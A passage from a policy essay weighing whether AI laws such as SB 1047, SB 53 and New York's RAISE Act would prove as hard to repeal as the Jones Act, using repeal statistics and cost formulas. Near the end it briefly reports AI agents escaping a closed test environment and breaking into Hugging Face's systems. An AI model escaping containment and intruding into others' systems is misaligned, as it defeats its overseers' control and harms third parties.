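Mowshowitz thought the proposal imposed too heavy a burden too early. Monthly testing would begin at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the executive order's figure. The agency would also score each application, partly on the applicant's resources and reputation. A company could spend a fortune preparing to train a model without knowing what score it needed. Officials could use the system to refuse Elon Musk a permit, or to keep out newcomers generally. Mowshowitz wanted clear safety requirements that would be sufficient for approval.

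Mowshowitz admitted that a determined company will find ways round clear requirements. Preventing that takes officials with discretion, who can then favor some companies over others. He didn't claim to have solved this. He also thought the bill was too lenient in one respect, because a company that was refused a permit could appeal to a board and then to the courts. In his view, the worse error would be to let a dangerous model through.

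### New York and the White House

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which resembled SB 1047 but required less. It applied to developers that had spent $100 million on training compute. They would have to publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours and not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Fines were capped at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mowshowitz strongly supported the bill in another *RTFB* post, though he called it "insufficient on its own". By his reading, it would have required nothing of New York's 9,000 AI startups, though a trade group had described it as an eviction notice for them.

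The bill he endorsed differs slightly from the law New York ended up with. California had meanwhile enacted SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks but leaves out SB 1047's yearly audits. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the entire New York text with SB 53's. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) write in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that the two states' laws now differ only in minor ways, though some of these differences matter.

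Mowshowitz soon defended both laws against the federal government. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page outline asking Congress for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Winters (2026), on the Consumer Federation of America's site, called it light on substance. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Mowshowitz objected that the outline said states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is a national matter, but proposed no national regulation of it either. In his reading, the outline's main purpose was to get rid of the two state laws "without substituting anything in return".

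Mowshowitz doesn't oppose preemption in principle. In 2024 he said that SB 1047 would ideally be a federal law, and in 2026 he could imagine accepting the White House plan if it spared state laws on frontier risks and Congress wrote the rest well. He praised the plan's protections against government censorship, and wanted it to go further by preventing occupational licensing rules from stopping people using AI for work such as medicine. Balsa might object to licensing rules of that kind.

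Mowshowitz suspected that Congress would block the states from regulating AI and then "probably never" write rules of its own. If he is right, the difficulty of changing federal law is a reason to worry about a bad ban on regulation as well as bad regulation.

### What he says about laws that last

Mowshowitz doesn't appear to have used the Jones Act as a warning about AI law. When he explains the Act in the 2024 interview, he doesn't mention AI bills, and he presents it as a law that people could repeal with the right approach. Balsa exists because he thinks a small effort can greatly raise the chances of repeal, which is nearly the opposite of saying that bad laws are permanent. The warning is an inference from his work on the Jones Act and on AI, although some of his remarks about AI bills do suggest it.

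Mowshowitz made this argument most plainly in an aside about the permit bill in April 2024. The bill would have given an agency wide powers until Congress passed a law to change them, which he wrote "presumably will never happen". He agreed that the rules should be flexible "so they do not become impossible to change", but noted that the bill made them easier to tighten than to loosen. The agency would have had to check every year that its thresholds were adequate, but would not have had to drop any that had become unnecessary. Mowshowitz wanted it to do both. He also wanted to delete a clause that would have let the agency bring back a rule Congress had rejected if it changed one threshold or penalty by 20%.

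Four months later, Mowshowitz cited the difficulty of changing laws in defense of SB 1047. Critics feared that officials would lower the bill's $100 million threshold until it caught small companies. He answered that nobody could do so "without passing another law". Earlier drafts had been more flexible, but opponents suspected that officials would abuse any flexibility. The final version was a sensible compromise that fixed the dollar figure and adjusted it only for inflation. Legislators' reluctance to pass new laws would have protected small companies, but it would also have made any mistakes in the bill hard to fix.

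Mowshowitz's closest account of a modest rule going bad is about the National Environmental Policy Act, the review law he wants to replace. He told 80,000 Hours that it began as a sensible requirement that builders document a project's effects on the environment. Then the requirements grew from four papers to hundreds of pages, and people with no connection to a project could sue over any missing detail. He admitted that he didn't know the exact history. The comparison with AI, which he doesn't make, is awkward for him because SB 1047 and the RAISE Act also consist largely of documentation requirements. The main difference is that only the attorney general could enforce those requirements, so a competitor couldn't hold up a model by finding a gap in the paperwork, though legislators could still add more requirements later.

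Regulators might also expand their own role. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that an agency set up to regulate AI models would gradually start regulating how people use them. Mowshowitz granted in August 2024 that agencies do expand in this way, but thought the danger much smaller after legislators removed a proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047. The removal answers the objection to that bill but is less reassuring about the long run, because Mowshowitz also expects that effective safety requirements will eventually have to be expensive.

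### Acting before a crisis

Mowshowitz replied to people who said it was too early to regulate AI that waiting would probably produce a worse law. If an AI system caused a disaster first, the public would demand action and legislators would hurriedly write a law without knowing much about what developers were doing. "A crisis does not typically make good law," he wrote in the guide to SB 1047. He expected any such law to be far harsher than that bill.

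No such crisis has occurred in the two years since the veto, so this remains untested. SB 53, a lighter law, followed SB 1047, which pleased people who thought the original went too far but disappointed Mowshowitz. His argument also assumes that legislators would react more calmly to a disaster if a mild law were already in place. Knowing more about the industry might help them, but they could still pass a harsh law.

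In the interview, Mowshowitz said that governments in a crisis turn to blunt measures that somebody has already worked out. He was therefore glad that campaigners were preparing the case for a pause in AI development, even though he thought a pause in the next six months almost impossible. He takes much the same approach to repealing the Jones Act, and wants Balsa's research and draft bill to be ready for a similar moment. He used the phrase "shovel ready" about both efforts. This connects his two projects more firmly than any lesson about permanent laws, and it implies that even an old and well-defended law can be repealed if a replacement is ready at the right time.

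### Why he works on shipping at all

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that it was a little quixotic to spend time on ships and housing while believing that AI might kill everyone. Mowshowitz answered that AI progress might turn out slower than he expects, and that these problems are neglected enough for a small effort to achieve a lot. But his main reason was that people who can't afford a home or a family, and who see no future worth protecting, won't care much when told that AI threatens the future. He said that people with some security and hope will think about the risk more clearly.

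Mowshowitz applied this to elites as well. He summarized the economist Tyler Cowen as arguing that America has made it so hard to build anything that AI is its only hope of growth. If the country were doing well without AI, Mowshowitz said, it would be much easier to persuade people to go slowly. He added that working on everyday problems might show the public that people who worry about AI care about ordinary lives too.

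This is plausible, but he offered no evidence that richer or more hopeful people judge AI risk better, and they might just worry less. It is also a weak reason to start with shipping. Kellogg and Sweeney estimated that the Jones Act adds about a cent and a half to the price of a gallon of gasoline on the East Coast, which is unlikely to change how anyone feels about the future. House prices might have that effect, but Balsa plans to work on housing later.

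## Whether AI rules are as hard to undo as the Jones Act

People who cite the Jones Act as a warning about AI regulation argue that a law creates groups that profit from it and defend it, and that legislatures rarely revisit old statutes. They therefore expect a bad AI law to last, and to do more harm as the technology changes in ways legislators hadn't foreseen. They conclude that legislators should demand much better reasons for an AI law than for one they could easily repeal.

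Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes the strongest version of this case, though he doesn't base it on shipping. He told Wiblin in September 2025 that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices limit later ones. Nobody knows yet whether AI companies will turn out more like utilities or like Standard Oil, so a law written now could address the wrong problem. Ball's example is open-source AI. He worries that a few AI companies could become dangerously powerful, and thinks freely available models might prevent this. A law aimed at rogue AI might discourage developers from releasing such models and so help concentrate power. Ball admits he may be wrong about open source, and uses that uncertainty as another reason to wait.

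A year earlier, in his Hyperdimensional essay on SB 1047, Ball had described how the politics could work. In his example, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools lose pupils. The teachers' union complains to legislators, who pressure the agency that holds the safety paperwork for the same models. The agency has little else to do and wants to protect its budget, so it finds fault with a developer's safety certificate, and legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers. Doctors or lawyers could do the same as the union.

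*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) goes further, arguing that new technologies rarely need their own statutes because courts can already apply the general law of fraud, contract and negligence to them. Ball, though a leading skeptic of AI regulation, accepts some new laws. He opposed SB 1047 but supported its lighter successor, SB 53, after new "reasoning models" impressed him.

### Who would defend an AI safety law?

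To predict which laws find defenders, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1980), in *The Politics of Regulation*, sorted policies by whether a few people or many benefit, and whether a few or many pay. When a few gain and many pay, the result is "client politics". Stanford's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives river and harbor projects as an example, and the Jones Act is another. When many gain and a few pay, as when Congress closes a loophole, the result is "entrepreneurial politics", because somebody has to rouse a public that wouldn't otherwise organize.

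A frontier safety law is much more like a law that closes a loophole. A handful of developers bear the direct cost, and they can afford lobbyists. The benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, is spread over everyone, and nobody notices it when the law works. Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, told the Niskanen Center that laws are likely to have trouble lasting when their beneficiaries are scattered and particular groups lose a lot. By this reasoning, supporters of a frontier law have more reason to worry that it will gradually erode than opponents have to worry that it will be permanent.

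A law like SB 1047 could still gain defenders. Auditors would have had an interest in keeping its yearly audits, but the sums would have been small. If ten developers had each paid $500,000, auditors would have earned a total of $5 million a year, a tiny fraction of the price of one new Jones Act container ship. A permit system covering thousands of companies would support a bigger compliance industry and would be harder to remove.

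Large AI companies are more plausible defenders. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a company of any size, so a large company may come to like a rule that burdens its smaller rivals more. Dickinson expects the biggest technology companies to shape AI law in this way. Exempting small developers, as SB 1047 did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier eventually loses the exemption.

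Ball's example of teachers is the closest match to the Jones Act. A rule that keeps AI out of a profession protects its members' incomes, and their customers pay for it. *The high price of regulating AI*, a Washington Examiner article by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye, says that Nevada and Illinois have already restricted AI therapy in a way that protects professionals and hurts poorer people who might prefer some help to none. There may be good reasons to restrict AI therapy, but therapists would have an interest in keeping the rule even if those reasons disappeared. The comparison with shipping is much stronger for these rules than for frontier laws, unless a frontier regulator also starts keeping AI out of professions.

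### How often legislatures change their minds

Congress does repeal important laws, but in bursts. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) describe how they compiled a list of major repeals from 1877 to 2012 using newspapers and reference books, because no official list exists. Repeals were most common when a united party took over Congress after a long time in the minority. For example, after Republicans won Congress in 1994, they repealed the Glass-Steagall banking rules, the main federal welfare program and the national speed limit.

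In most years, repealing a law is harder than passing a new one. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa reports on a study that divided every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types and found that repeal bills were the least likely to pass either chamber. Sponsors of a new law can keep adjusting it until enough members like it, but a repeal offers only a return to the previous rules. The party that passed the law also doesn't want to give its rivals a victory. Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly, so legislators may not correct their mistakes. Repeal is most likely in a law's first ten years, and the chance falls sharply after that.

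Legislators have other ways to undo a law. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, but cut its penalty for going without insurance to zero. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found in *After Enactment* that Congress commonly restructures or ends federal programs. According to Patashnik's summary of their figures, a program has a 4 to 5% chance of changing or ending in each year of its first decade, including a 1% chance of ending outright. Lewis found that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997.

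These numbers probably understate how durable regulations are. A prohibition, unlike a spending program, can stay in force without money from Congress. Closing an agency doesn't always end its work. The Coast Guard, for example, now has the duties of the old Steamboat Inspection Service. State policies that narrowly won referendums since 1900 were over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force decades later than those that narrowly lost.

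Airline regulation is the best-known counterexample to the Jones Act. For forty years a federal board controlled where airlines could fly and what they could charge. Quirk (1985) writes in *The Politics of Deregulation* that economists almost unanimously considered such regulation inefficient, but political scientists expected it to last because agencies, industries and members of Congress all seemed to benefit. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 anyway, and trucking and telephone service also opened to competition around that time. *What caused airline deregulation* argues that an industry keeps control of its regulator only while the arrangement satisfies politicians' constituents, and that the airline board's own policies helped upset that arrangement. Shipping reformers have a harder job because hardly anyone sees coastal freight bills the way travelers see airfares.

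Prohibition was even harder to undo, because repeal required a constitutional amendment. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies three major campaigns since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure. The campaign against Prohibition succeeded after 14 years, while those against the Affordable Care Act and part of the Taft–Hartley labor law have failed so far.

### The trouble with a famous survivor

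Patashnik thinks people call government programs immortal because they see only the ones that survived. Using the Jones Act as evidence has the same problem, since people chose it because it had lasted.

If Congress had passed 1,000 laws in 1920 and each had a 5% chance of repeal every year, about four would still be in force in 2026, and people would write essays about those four. If the yearly chance were 1%, about 345 would remain. A single surviving law is compatible with either rate, so we can't use it to determine which is closer to the truth. The Jones Act does show that a costly law can last a century when it has committed defenders.

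### What has happened to AI rules so far

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. This ended the order's reporting requirement for large training runs. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, so the revocation doesn't show how long a statute would last.

Colorado's AI Act is a better test because it was a statute. It would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree in their regular session in 2025, and a special session only postponed the law to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In April 2026 a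 federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement that drops several of the original's main requirements and focuses on transparency and consumers' rights. The 2024 law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

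A state legislature got rid of an AI statute in two years, under the same governor who had signed it. But the circumstances were unusually favorable, because the governor had doubts from the start and the law had no time to create an industry that depended on it. Even then, legislators needed three attempts, and they replaced the law instead of simply removing it.

The European Union has only delayed its rules. An amendment to its AI Act, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans that start on December 2, 2026. CMS (2026) reports that the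 rules for general-purpose models, which cover the largest AI systems, have applied since August 2025.

In both Colorado and Europe, legislators changed duties that hadn't started yet, and Europe kept the ones that had. This is consistent with the idea that laws get harder to remove once people have adapted to them, though two cases aren't much evidence. The record so far shows that legislators can back out of an AI law before it takes effect, but not yet whether they can do so ten years later.

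### What a lasting mistake costs

Suppose a bad law costs C a year, the chance of repeal in any year is h, and people discount future costs at 3% a year. Later years count for less because the law may have been repealed by then and because of discounting, so the expected cost over all future years is about C/(h + 0.03). For an entrenched law with h at 1%, this is 25C, nearly six times the cost of about 4.3C for a law with h at 20%, which lasts five years on average.

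If the law's cost also grows at a yearly rate g, the formula becomes C/(h + 0.03 − g), provided g is smaller than h + 0.03. Growth of 2% a year doubles the cost of the entrenched law to 50C but raises that of the short-lived one only to about 4.8C. A law's cost can grow as technology changes. For example, a British law of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on the road, which made some sense for a twelve-ton steam engine. By the 1890s inventors were building light motor cars, and Parliament didn't free them from the rule until 1896. AI is changing faster than road vehicles did, so the cost of a rule that slows it down could grow quickly.

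The skeptics' argument has a gap, because the formula also applies to the benefits of a good law. A bill might be equally likely to turn out good, doing C of good every year, or bad, doing C of harm every year. If both versions would last equally long, the bill's expected value is zero. If legislators have a 20% chance each year of repealing the bad version and a 1% chance of repealing the good one, the bill is worth about 10C, and if those rates are reversed, it loses about 10C.

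The persistence of laws therefore justifies a high bar for passing them only if bad laws outlast good ones or laws get worse with age. Bad laws probably do last longer when an organized group profits from them, as in shipping. With a frontier safety law, the companies that have to comply would press for repeal whether the law was good or bad. Ball also argues that legislators who wait will know more, which doesn't depend on bad laws lasting longer. That is a good reason to delay if legislators learn quickly and little goes wrong in the meantime.

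### Making a law easier to undo

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the law's defenders must win a vote to keep it. Laye recommends sunsets for narrow AI laws. If a bad law had a 1% yearly chance of repeal, adding a five-year sunset that legislators let take effect would cut its expected cost from 25C to about 4.5C.

Legislators often keep funding programs after their authorization expires. The National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure* counts 457 such federal programs. A regulation is different, since companies can ignore a duty that has lapsed. The more serious problem is that sunsets also end good laws. Patashnik advises legislators to put short time limits on programs with strong constituencies, which will fight for renewal, and to make programs with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as they can. A frontier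 safety law has scattered beneficiaries, so a sunset might end it even if it was working.

Thresholds that officials can adjust have different weaknesses. Ball expects any fixed amount of computing power to become a poor guide to danger, which suggests letting officials update it. But he also objected that a draft of SB 1047 would have let its new agency lower the threshold for modified models whenever it liked, allowing it to regulate almost any AI product used in teaching or law. Officials may also leave a threshold unchanged when it needs updating. Dickinson describes how the procedures for changing federal rules have become so burdensome that agencies avoid making changes.

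The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) suggests passing a law now that takes effect only when AI has made it cheap to obey. In its example, a rule on exporting dangerous models would start once a tool could identify them with error rates of at most 1%, at a cost of no more than $10,000 per model. This would protect small companies from high compliance costs. But a government official would have to decide that such a tool existed, and LawAI admits that an administration hostile to regulation could delay this for years.

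### Bans on regulation can last too

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state laws aimed specifically at AI, as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) defends the moratorium partly by citing precedents, which show how durable such bans can be. The 1978 airline law also stopped states from regulating fares and routes. A 1998 law limiting taxes on internet access was temporary at first, and Congress made it permanent in 2016.

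In Wilson's terms, a ban on state AI laws looks more like the Jones Act than a frontier safety law does. AI companies would save a lot of money and trouble, while any increase in risk would be spread across the public. If the ban turned out to be a mistake, the companies would be well placed to defend it. The temporary version would have ended after ten years, but that is about how long Ragusa gives a law before repeal becomes unlikely. The argument that AI laws should face a high bar because they are hard to undo therefore applies to this ban too.

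### Harm that no legislature can repeal

Supporters of regulation also answer that some harm from AI would be harder to undo than any law. In the formula, h is zero for an irreversible harm, so a permanent loss of D a year costs about 33D. That is only a third more than the same yearly loss under a law with a 1% chance of repeal each year. Irreversibility therefore matters less than it seems to, and the reply depends mostly on how large and likely the harm is. If AI could kill everyone, a law that made this even slightly less likely could be worth a century of compliance costs. A skeptic would have to show that the law wouldn't reduce the risk, or that it might cause a comparable disaster itself. Ball's fear of locking in the power of a few companies is an argument that the law might cause such a disaster.

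Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept much of the skeptics' case. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but start building the expertise, legal powers and sources of information they might need, because doing so takes years. The need for information became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded that voluntary reports weren't enough and called for mandatory ones.

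A reporting law could last a long time without costing much. If ten companies each spent $1 million a year on reports that proved useless, and the law had a 1% chance of repeal each year, the expected cost would be $250 million, less than the price of one of Matson's new ships. That figure would be far too low if Ball is right that an agency with many reports on file would soon find other uses for them.
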